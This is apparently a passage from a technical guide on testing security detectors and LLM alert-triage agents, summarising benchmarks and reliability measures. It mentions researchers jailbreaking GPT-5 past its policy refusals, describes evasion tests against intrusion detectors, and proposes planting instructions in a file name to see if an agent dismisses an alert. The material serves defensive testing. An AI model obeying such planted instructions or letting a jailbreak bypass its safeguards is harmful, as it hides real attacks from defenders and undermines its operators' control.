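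### Holding out whole attack families

A time split tests the detector on a mix of new families and new versions of old ones, so the average score can hide total failure on the new families. The third step is therefore to remove every example of one family from the training data, then test the detector on that family and on harmless items. This keeps testers from mistaking recognition of new versions of known families for an ability to detect new families.

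Bouke and colleagues held out two attack families, bots (infected machines that take orders from an attacker) and infiltration (which imitated ordinary web sessions). The test contained 159 attack flows, all but two from bots, and 182,177 harmless flows. None of the models detected any of the attacks, yet those with conventional or combined features still had F1 scores above 0.998.

The high score is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic in proportion to the number of flows in each class. F1 for attacks was 0, but attacks made up only 0.09% of the flows, so the weighted score almost entirely reflected the F1 for harmless traffic, which was about 0.999. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 0.9987 on this test, slightly above the best model's 0.9984. Buyers should therefore ask for the detection rate and the number of samples for each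 held-out family. Two families are too few to show that such models always fail on new attacks, and the infiltration figure is based on only two flows.

Malware classifiers can perform worse on new variants of known families, not just on new families. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) tested both cases, using new variants of known families in one test and families absent from the training data in another. The models they studied sort Android apps by kind of malware and score over 94% on the standard benchmark. Their performance dropped by up to 45% on unseen variants of known families.

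### Testing on another network

A model can pass the first three steps because of a peculiarity of the network its data came from. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many times other machines may forward it, and the counter's starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In a widely used Australian collection, the attacks and the normal traffic came from different machines, and Bouke and colleagues found that this counter alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.989. A model trained on that collection may do little more than recognise the laboratory's equipment. Arp and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, and testing the model on data from a second network can expose it.

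Bouke and colleagues ran such a test on a model that used only entropy features. Its F1 was 0.965 on held-back data from the 2017 Canadian collection and 0.606 on a similar collection from 2018. A program that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.60 on the 2018 data, and the model detected only 6% of the attacks there. One likely cause is that the main signal reversed, since attack flows had higher average entropy than harmless flows in the 2017 data but lower average entropy in the 2018 data. The study did not test conventional features in this way, so it does not show that entropy features are worse.

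Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared a classical model with a language model on a single network, across networks and under evasion. The classical model, XGBoost, combines 100 small decision trees. They trained the language model, RoBERTa, further on flow records written out as text. They used the Australian collection and the 2018 Canadian one, converted to the same format, with equal numbers of attack and harmless flows. The F1 scores here are ordinary F1, calculated for attacks only.

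| Test | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, Australian | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Same network, Canadian | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Trained on Australian, tested on Canadian | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Trained on Canadian, tested on Australian | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Evasion, attacks moved 20% towards normal | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| Evasion, attacks moved 50% towards normal | 0.772 | 0.945 |

RoBERTa and XGBoost, both trained on Australian data, would have tied in the usual test on the same network. On the Canadian network, both detected 87% of the attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged 78% of the harmless flows and XGBoost flagged 27%. RoBERTa's F1 score of 0.658 is a little below the 0.667 that a program would get on this balanced set by flagging everything. XGBoost did better, but a 27% false-positive rate would also be too high for practical use, so neither model could be deployed on that network.

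Even that win is doubtful. Atif and Ali tried three feature sets, removing more suspected laboratory artefacts each time. XGBoost's F1 on the Canadian network was 0.05 with the first set, 0.03 with the second and 0.81 with the third, while its same-network score hardly changed. They kept the third set and reported 0.81 as the result. They therefore chose the features partly using XGBoost's test scores, but not RoBERTa's, which is close to the biased tuning that Arp and colleagues warn about. Both models failed when trained on the Canadian network and tested on the other one, a test that played no part in choosing the features.

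A buyer can run its own version of this test because the vendor has not seen the buyer's network. The buyer's team can run the detector for a few weeks, set to alert but not block, and count the false alarms. To measure misses, the team has to add attacks at known times.

### Trying to evade the detector

The attacks used in the first four steps were not aimed at the detector being tested. Testing only with these leaves out an attacker who adapts to the detector, an error that Arp and colleagues call an inappropriate threat model. In an evasion test, the tester alters malicious items to look more normal, then measures the attack success rate, which is the share of those items that the detector passes as harmless.

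Atif and Ali moved the figures describing each attack flow part of the way towards those of the average harmless flow, with limits to prevent impossible values such as negative byte counts. At 10% of the way, XGBoost and RoBERTa both kept an F1 of at least 0.97. XGBoost's F1 dropped to 0.62 at 20%, rose to 0.82 at 40%, then fell again, while RoBERTa's stayed at or above 0.88 up to 70%. The measured gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on the strength tested. Atif and Ali suggest that XGBoost is brittle because its decision trees use hard cut-offs, so a small change in a flow can change its classification, but they did not test this. They trained RoBERTa only once for each network, so another run might give different figures.

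The test also included unaltered harmless flows, which not every evasion study does. Without them, a model that flagged everything would look robust. RoBERTa's false-positive rate stayed at 0.8%, so its resistance to evasion in this test did not come from flagging everything. However, it processed only about a hundred flows a second, compared with about a million for XGBoost, which would make it too slow to monitor a busy network directly.

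Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report a more severe failure. Their random forest had an accuracy of 99.98% on clean data and lost 73 percentage points under the smallest change they tried. But their features included flow identifiers and timestamps, which describe the recording more than the attack, so the clean score was probably inflated and the size of the drop is weak evidence of how a well-built detector would perform.

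Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested eight evasion methods on fifteen detectors and cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 3% with a group of models trained on altered attacks. But the altered attacks came from a separate stand-in model, so the attacker could not study the defence itself. Arp and colleagues recommend a harder test, which assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works and adapts to it.

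All these tests alter numbers in a table, so they may count evasions that would stop a real attack from working. They may also miss better evasions, because moving every attack towards the same average is crude. If a product will act on its own verdicts, the buyer should pay authorised specialists to test it with real files or traffic in an isolated environment. The test report should count an evasion only if the attack still works, and should state how many attempts the testers made and what they knew about the detector.

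### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a detector gets through a test without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can reject any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a detector has no failures in 300 trials, that supports a claim that its failure rate is below 1%. A claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Claims about misses must be tested on malicious items, and claims about false alarms on harmless ones. The insurer in the previous section allows a false-positive rate of at most 0.015%, so it would need a test of 20,000 harmless attachments without one false alarm.

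A good product can easily fail such a test. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.005%, a third of the insurer's limit, would still raise at least one false alarm in 20,000 attachments about 63% of the time. One false alarm raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the insurer could extend the test to about 32,000 attachments and allow one false alarm.

Independent test samples are harder to get than a large number of samples. Testing a detector on 3,000 slightly different copies of one malicious program is closer to running one trial than 3,000. Atif and Ali used 15,000 attack flows in their evasion test, but only about 8,350 were distinct. When they moved the flows all the way to the harmless average, all 15,000 became identical in every figure they had altered, and they rightly discarded the result as one decision repeated 15,000 times. A tester should count malware families,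 or separate attacks, as well as files.

The bound assumes that future items will resemble a random draw from the same source as the test items, so it stops applying when an attacker adapts and picks items the detector misses. By the same arithmetic, if one in a thousand random variations of his program gets past the detector, 3,000 attempts on his own copy of the product give him a 95% chance of finding one. He can then send that version to every target, and the detector will miss it every time until the vendor reacts. The detector's failure rate on the test collection may still be 0.1%, and more random trials would only measure that rate more precisely. A more useful measure against such an attacker is how much work an evasion took.

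### Independent product tests

Few buyers can do all of this themselves, so they rely on outside laboratories. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, engineers re-enact the known behaviour of particular groups against each product and publish what it detected at each step. MITRE gives no overall score or ranking. In the 2025 round, it imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, an espionage group linked to China, and included attacks on cloud services for the first time.

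Unlike the flow studies above, these evaluations cover a whole intrusion. They don't test novel attacks, since the techniques are public and vendors learn in advance which groups to expect. MITRE began checking for false positives only in the 2024 round, and a short list of harmless actions cannot establish a low rate. If a round had 30 of them, a product with no false alarms would have shown only that its false-positive rate was below about 10%, a thousand times the limit calculated earlier for rare attacks. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection and no false positives after the 2025 round. Both claims can be true, but a buyer cannot use them to estimate how many alerts to expect on an ordinary day. Vendors also choose whether to take part. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out in 2025, which left eleven vendors.

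AV-Comparatives in Austria and AV-TEST in Germany concentrate on malware. Both test up-to-date products against new malicious files and web addresses, so the test data are newer than the training data. They also check for false alarms on harmless software. They test the complete product that customers will run, including its lists of known threats, so it is hard to judge the learned model alone from the results. AV-TEST awards up to six points each for protection, speed and usability (which covers false alarms). In 2025 most consumer products scored at or close to the maximum of 18, so the scores can identify a poor product but do little to distinguish between good ones.

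Small samples also limit what these tests can show. AV-Comparatives' real-world test uses a few hundred live cases per round, and a product that blocked all of 400 would have shown only that its miss rate is below about 0.75% for attacks like those in the sample. AV-Comparatives lets vendors choose their own settings in its tests of business products. A buyer should ask for those settings and use them in its trial, because a product set to block more aggressively may raise far more false alarms on the buyer's software than it did in the laboratory.

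## Testing language-model agents that investigate alerts

The product tests above suit detectors, which normally give the same file the same score every time. But a triage agent's language model chooses what to look up, reads the result and chooses again, so two investigations of the same alert can take different routes. In the earlier example of sign-ins from Lisbon and Singapore, the agent might find the company's remote-access exit on one run and correctly close the alert. On another run, it might skip that check and escalate. On a third, the search of the sign-in logs might time out, or return nothing because the logs arrived late, and the agent would have to decide what the missing records meant.

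A single accuracy figure does not show these differences or the missed attacks. In the largest triage test described below, the best of five standard methods gave the right verdict on about 93% of alerts but closed 40% of the alerts that came from an attack.

### Running the same case again

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of how dependably an agent works, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers found these four concerns recurring in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

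To measure outcome consistency, the tester runs each case several times under the same conditions and records *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The case scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the mean over all cases. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

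1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.6² = 0.36 on that case. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the same as one that succeeds every time, because the formula measures only repeatability. A triage agent that closed every alert without reading it would therefore score 1 on every case. With only five runs per case, an agent that flipped a coin would average 0.2 over many cases instead of 0, because five flips often come out lopsided.

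A stricter measure is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all eight runs succeed when *k* = 8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

Suppose that agents A and B are both right 90% of the time. Agent A gets the same 90% of cases right on every run, even over eight runs, so its outcome consistency is 1. Agent B has a 90% chance of getting each case right on each run, so it gets only 43% of cases right on all eight runs, and its outcome consistency is 0.64. Agent A is easier to manage, because the team can find the kind of alert it gets wrong and send those alerts to a person. Until the team does this, an intruder who finds that kind of alert can rely on the agent to get it wrong every time.

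### Tool faults, confidence and harm

The full set of measures is as follows. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2*p* − 1)² over all cases |
| | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
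| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where *v* is the average relative spread in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with renamed fields and changed formats |
| | Wording | The same ratio, with rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
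| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, over tasks that have one |

The robustness ratios should be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that is right half the time with or without faults scores a perfect 1.

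Calibration and discrimination both matter to a team that wants the agent to close only the alerts on which it reports high confidence. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every alert and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the team choose which closures to check. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the AUC from the previous section, computed on the agent's confidence instead of a detector's score.

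The two safety measures combine into a risk score, which is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.99, yet it would commit ten violations a day if it handled 500 alerts. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere cannot hide rare but serious harm.

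### Results for fifteen models

They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 general questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Those errors had also distorted the reliability scores, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

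Over those two years of releases, reliability improved far less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across the models, even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero wherever they could. Some variation remains at that setting, for example because rounding errors depend on how busy the server is. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

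Such tests are still needed even as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that no current model is close to that limit. Their data also give little reason to wait for one that is, because smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Most models handled tool faults and renamed fields well, but many did worse with rephrased instructions. The fault test was mild, though. The test software disrupted 20% of tool calls, then retried each disrupted call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Only 2% of the injected faults were empty responses, so an agent would encounter an empty response that persisted through the retries about once in 2,400 calls. High scores on this test are therefore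 weak evidence of how well agents handle empty search results, which were a major problem in triage.

Neither benchmark involves security work, and Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks. Their results are a good reason to repeat every test, but a security team can't use them to estimate how often a triage agent will change its verdict.

### Five methods on 1,247 alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested alert triage in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. For their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, they replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a SIEM (a searchable store of an organisation's logs and alerts). The agent receives one alert, searches the store for whatever else it needs, and then escalates or dismisses it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022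 from ordinary activity, such as people logging in to their email.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- ReAct chooses each search after reading the result of the last one.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
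- Self-Refine reviews its own verdict and may revise it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and may then revise it.

Of the five methods, the simplest, Direct-Prompt, missed the fewest attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification missed the most (70.2%), although it processed more than six times as much text per alert. Self-Consistency, which uses majority voting, also missed more than Direct-Prompt (54.2%).

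Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing suspicious happened or that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. None of the five methods included a check that the search had been wide enough.

Across all five, the agents closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, 937 of them correctly and 211 wrongly. They were right 82% of the time, which is no better than closing alerts at random, because 82% of the sample was benign.

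This is a correlation, and some attack alerts may be hard both to search for and to judge. However, some evidence suggests that the searches themselves mattered. On the 120 attack alerts for which Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records.

Reviewing their own verdicts made both Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. It made 74 of these 95 changes after only rereading records it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and changed 132 right ones to wrong. Review made Self-Refine more likely to call an alert an attack, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. It made Chain-of-Verification less likely to do so, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell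 from 121 to 67. When a vendor says that its agent double-checks its work, the buyer should ask how many wrong verdicts the check corrects and how many right ones it changes to wrong.

An agent should also need more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because people may never look at a dismissed alert again. Four of the five methods retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

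### Separating the proposal from the decision

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent to avoid these faults. AIDA, short for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis, has four parts that share a log to which they can add entries but never overwrite them:

- The Strategist plans the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
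- The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence of an innocent explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case, and an empty search is not enough by itself.

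In one case, the Strategist found seven successful email logins to one account within three minutes and proposed, with 95% confidence, that they were an attack. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the internal network, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% needed to escalate every attack alert and nothing else. It took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or about $330 a day for a team that receives 3,000 alerts. The cheapest of the other methods cost less than two cents per alert.

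The debate between the parts contributed less to this result than the design suggests. No case went to a second round. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 alerts were false alarms. The Strategist had therefore already found all 218 attack alerts that AIDA escalated.

A separate test on 300 of the alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist working alone caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, as many as the complete system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The extra parts cut false alarms from five to one, but the resulting difference in F1 could be due to chance. For a team that mainly fears missed attacks, the easiest part to copy is probably the Strategist's instruction to record a search that returns nothing as an unresolved gap.

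The result also depends heavily on the model. The researchers ran the complete design with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.95. A small model from the Qwen family scored highest, ahead of models up to 13 times its size.

### A lookup that beats the agent

The study's own breakdown of alerts by detection rule casts doubt on the headline figure. Two rules, both of which fire when a web server answers requests with errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have 220 hits, 5 misses and no false alarms. Its precision would be 1 and its detection rate 220/225, or 97.8%, so

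F1 = 2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 5) ≈ 0.99.

AIDA scored 0.958. The lookup would beat it without investigating anything.

That lookup is unsuitable for deployment because its author would need to know the answers in advance, and because broken links and faulty software also trigger such rules on a live network. But the comparison shows that the benchmark barely tests the difficult part of triage, which is telling attacks from innocent activity when both trigger the same rule. The sample contains very few attack alerts of that kind. The clearest example is a rule about encrypted connections, with 3 attack alerts and 273 benign ones. An agent may therefore get a high overall score mainly by classifying web errors as suspicious. AIDA's developers had also tuned its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have given it an advantage.

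AIDA caught only one of the five alerts in the sample that did not come from web scanning. Three of those five came from service scans and two from an intruder gaining administrator rights. Of AIDA's seven misses in total, three may have been unavoidable, because their log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

Counting alerts also misrepresents how much each error matters. Of the attack alerts, 126 came from searches for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from scans of WordPress, a program for running websites. An analyst who saw a few of these would know that someone was scanning. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 attack alerts, so it would probably have exposed the scanning despite missing 70% of them. The two alerts about administrator rights made up less than 1% of the total, but they were the most important ones to catch.

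The comparison between methods still has some value. All six had the same model, alerts and search tools, and the shortcut was equally available to them, but the five standard methods dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Their investigation records show them closing alerts because searches returned nothing and abandoning correct verdicts after further reasoning. Those habits would be dangerous on any network. The size of AIDA's lead is much less certain. Each method ran only once per alert, so the study doesn't measure consistency. The alerts also aren't independent, because so many came from the same few scans, and this makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are.

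Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second recorded attack, with 337 alerts. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. Even if the attack alerts were independent, there were so few that the true miss rate could be as high as 25%. For the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with the Strategist's verdict.

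In any system whose parts share one model and one set of evidence, the parts can fail together. Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if they failed independently, but the full 10% if they always failed on the same cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of how established engineering methods apply to AI, cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

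### Higher scores on an easier task

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues report far better triage results in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026). Their benchmark, SIABench, was published in March 2026 and has 135 triage alerts in two sets. The smaller set comes from the 2017 Canadian collection used in the previous section.

| Model | Attack alerts caught, larger set (of 50) | Benign alerts dismissed, larger set (of 50) | Attack alerts caught, smaller set (of 5) | Benign alerts dismissed, smaller set (of 30) |
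|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5 was right on 98% of the larger set and 97% of the smaller one. It is a newer model than GPT-4.1, but it also had an easier task. In SIABench, the agent receives a short recording of the relevant traffic with each alert, so it can't search in the wrong place. In the larger set, the attacks and the harmless traffic came from separate recordings, so an agent could do well by judging whether a recording looked hostile, without working out what had caused the alert.

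The samples are too small to support a decision about deployment. Two misses in 50 are consistent with a true miss rate between 0.5% and 14%, and one miss in five is consistent with a rate as high as 72%. All four models caught four of the five attacks in the smaller set, so it does not show which of them misses fewer. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 benign alerts, but by the 3/*n* rule its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4%.

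SIABench also includes 25 longer investigations with 229 questions, such as which machine an intruder scanned and what he downloaded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per investigation, but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every answer right in 5. Early errors often caused later ones. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic can't answer any questions about it. The researchers repeated these investigations three times with two older models. Scores were fairly stable, though one model varied more on the harder cases. They report no repeated runs for triage.

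GPT-5 rejected some of the tasks as violations of its usage policy, and Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safety rules, to get it through the full set. A security team can't rely on jailbreaks in its operations, so it should count every refusal as a missing answer, just as it would count an outage of the hosted model.

### A test protocol

According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence for the exact configuration in use. Testers should therefore first record the model version, the prompt, the tools and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, they should retest whatever the change could affect.

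The test alerts should come from the team's own past cases and from attacks that authorised specialists stage on its network. As far as possible, each detection rule should contribute both real attacks and harmless activity. The testers should also score a simple lookup by rule number. If it does as well as the agent, the test is too easy. They can then proceed as follows:

1. Run every alert at least five times, at different times of day and with the settings planned for live use. Report how many attack alerts the agent escalates in every run, in some runs and in none. Repeated runs measure consistency but don't enlarge the sample, so 60 alerts run five times still count as 60 cases in the 3/*n* calculation.
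2. Make the tools fail. Inject time-outs, error messages, cut-off results and empty results, and let some faults last for the whole investigation. The agent passes if it reports the fault and escalates. Pan and colleagues likewise count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its evidence is incomplete and hands the case to a person.
3. Rename fields and change formats, for example from "source_ip" to "sourceIp" and from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Rabanser and colleagues made changes of this kind, but their software translated the agent's requests back into the old names before running them. Test without that help as well. A log store may answer a search on an outdated field name with no records instead of an error, and the agent may take that as a reason to close the alert.
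4. Remove logs. When the agent escalates an attack alert, delete the records it relied on and run the case again. If it now closes the alert, it fails, because losing evidence is never a reason to close a case. Intruders delete logs too.
5. Plant instructions in text that an attacker could control, such as a file name that tells the agent to treat the alert as harmless. The measures of Rabanser and colleagues don't cover attacks of this kind.

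The report should give the number of wrongly closed attack alerts for each condition and show whether any staged attack had all of its alerts closed. The invented results below are for an agent tested on 100 attack alerts and 1,900 benign ones, averaged over the repeated runs.

| Condition | Attack alerts wrongly closed | Benign alerts escalated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 95 | 95.1% |
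| Tool faults | 8 | 130 | 93.1% |
| Renamed fields | 12 | 80 | 95.4% |
| Missing logs | 30 | 70 | 95.0% |

After someone renames the log fields, this agent is at its most accurate, but it closes four times as many attack alerts as normal. When logs are missing, it closes ten times as many as normal, and its accuracy hardly changes. A team with these results might let the agent close alerts only while separate software confirms that the logs are arriving and the field names are unchanged. If either check failed, the team would send every alert to an analyst.

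## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and declining to decide

A team can use ordinary software to check that its logs are arriving, but it is harder to check whether a new file or connection resembles anything in a model's training data. An input that does not is called out-of-distribution, and the model's test results are no evidence about its output on that input. A system can respond with abstention, declining to decide the case and passing it to another check or to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. Abstention helps only if the system abstains on cases it would have got wrong, and recent tests show that many malware detectors are poor at identifying these cases.

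### Why a classifier always has an answer

A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even an input far from all its training examples. The standard benchmark that Tran and colleagues studied has five classes of Android app: two kinds of advertising software, downloaders, trojans and harmless apps. A model with only these classes must put a spyware app into one of them.

The model may also report high confidence. Many detectors add up a weight for each feature they find in a file, such as a permission or a web address, and convert the total score *s* into a probability that the file is malicious:

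probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A score of 0 gives a 50% probability that the file is malicious, a score of 4 gives 98% and a score of 8 gives 99.97%. The score depends on how far the file lies from the boundary between the two classes, and it can keep growing in regions with no training examples. Suppose a company releases an enormous app that combines a chat program, a bank and a game. No app in the training data was like it, but so many of its features have a small malicious weight that its score reaches 8. The model then gives a 99.97% probability that the app is malicious, even though its developers never tested it on that kind of app.

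The same mechanism can hide an attack. A model has weights only for the features its developers chose. If new malware relies on an Android function introduced later, that function does not affect the score, and the rest of the app may look harmless.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) cites earlier findings that the confidence of modern neural networks is often a poor guide to how often they are right. These networks frequently give wrong answers with high confidence on out-of-distribution inputs.

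### Confidence and distance

The easiest warning signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. For example, a system might abstain whenever its confidence in a verdict is below 80%. This catches files near the boundary, where a small change would reverse the verdict, but misses the enormous app, which is unfamiliar yet far from the boundary.

Distance from the training data can catch it. CADE, a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2021, uses a neural network to turn each file into a short list of numbers. Training arranges these so that files from the same group, such as one malware family or all harmless software, lie close together. CADE then finds the centre of each group and measures how far a new file is from it. Some groups are more spread out than others, so it adjusts for that. The score is the smallest value, over all groups, of

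|*d* − *m*| / *v*,

where *d* is the new file's distance from the group's centre, *m* is the median distance of the group's own training files, and *v* is their typical deviation from that median. In a group with *m* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, a file at distance 2.2 scores 0.4, so it looks like an ordinary member. A file at distance 5 scores 6. If every other group gives it a high score too, CADE flags it as unfamiliar.

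A verdict can be correct despite a high score. For example, a harmless game may be far from every group because it was built with a new toolkit, and the classifier may still label it correctly.

### Conformal evaluation, step by step

Conformal evaluation compares a new item with past examples of the class that the detector has just assigned it to. It came into malware detection in 2017 with a system called Transcend. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, later worked out why it should succeed and built a faster version, Transcendent. Suppose a detector has classified a new app as harmless. The evaluator works as follows:

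1. Choose a measure of strangeness. For a detector that draws a straight boundary between the classes, this can be closeness to the boundary, so that borderline apps count as the strangest.
2. Score the calibration examples of the predicted class. Here these are 1,000 apps known to be harmless, which the developers kept out of the model's training.
3. Compute the share of those examples that are at least as strange as the new app. If 12 of the 1,000 are, the share is 0.012. This number is the app's p-value, which Barbero and colleagues also call its credibility.
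4. Abstain if the p-value is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the evaluator rejects the verdict "harmless".

If 400 of the 1,000 calibration apps had been at least as strange, the p-value would have been 0.4 and the verdict would have stood.

With a threshold of 0.05, a detector abstains on apps that fall among the strangest 5%, which includes about 5% of new apps even when they are just like the calibration apps. A detector that scores 10,000 apps a day would therefore abstain on about 500 of them. If it starts abstaining on 15%, the incoming apps have probably changed. Barbero and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, searching for the pair of thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the accepted calibration apps while rejecting fewer than 15%.

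The calibration apps must be new to the model, or they will seem less strange than they should. Transcend originally removed one training app at a time, retrained the model without it and then scored that app. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Setting aside one part of the data for calibration instead took 11.5 hours. They also tried a "cross-conformal" version, which splits the data into several parts, calibrates on each in turn and accepts a verdict by majority vote. It took 36.6 hours but used all the data.

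### Two assumptions and what their failure reveals

Conformal evaluation uses calculations from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The user chooses how often the set must contain the correct label, such as 95% of the time, and the method guarantees at least that rate under two assumptions. The first is exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new item were equally likely to appear in any order. The second is the closed-world assumption, which means that every new item belongs to one of the classes in the training data.

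To build the set, the method computes a p-value for each label and keeps the labels with p-values above 0.05. If an app's p-values are 0.32 for harmless and 0.08 for malicious, the set contains both labels. If they are 0.012 and 0.003, the set is empty. An empty set must be wrong in a closed world, where every app is either harmless or malicious, and conformal prediction counts it towards the permitted 5% error rate. Conformal evaluation instead treats the low p-values as a sign that one of the assumptions has failed, probably because the app is unlike anything in the training data.

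The evaluator is therefore most useful when the guarantee no longer applies. Even with a threshold of 0.05, more than 5% of the accepted verdicts may be wrong, and no theorem limits how many.

The result also depends on the measure of strangeness. If strangeness means closeness to the boundary, the enormous app with a score of 8 is among the least strange malicious apps. Its p-value is close to 1, so the evaluator accepts the verdict. With this measure, the p-values rank the apps that the detector calls malicious in the same order as the detector's confidence does. The evaluator, however, compares each verdict only with examples of the same class.

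### The Transcendent test

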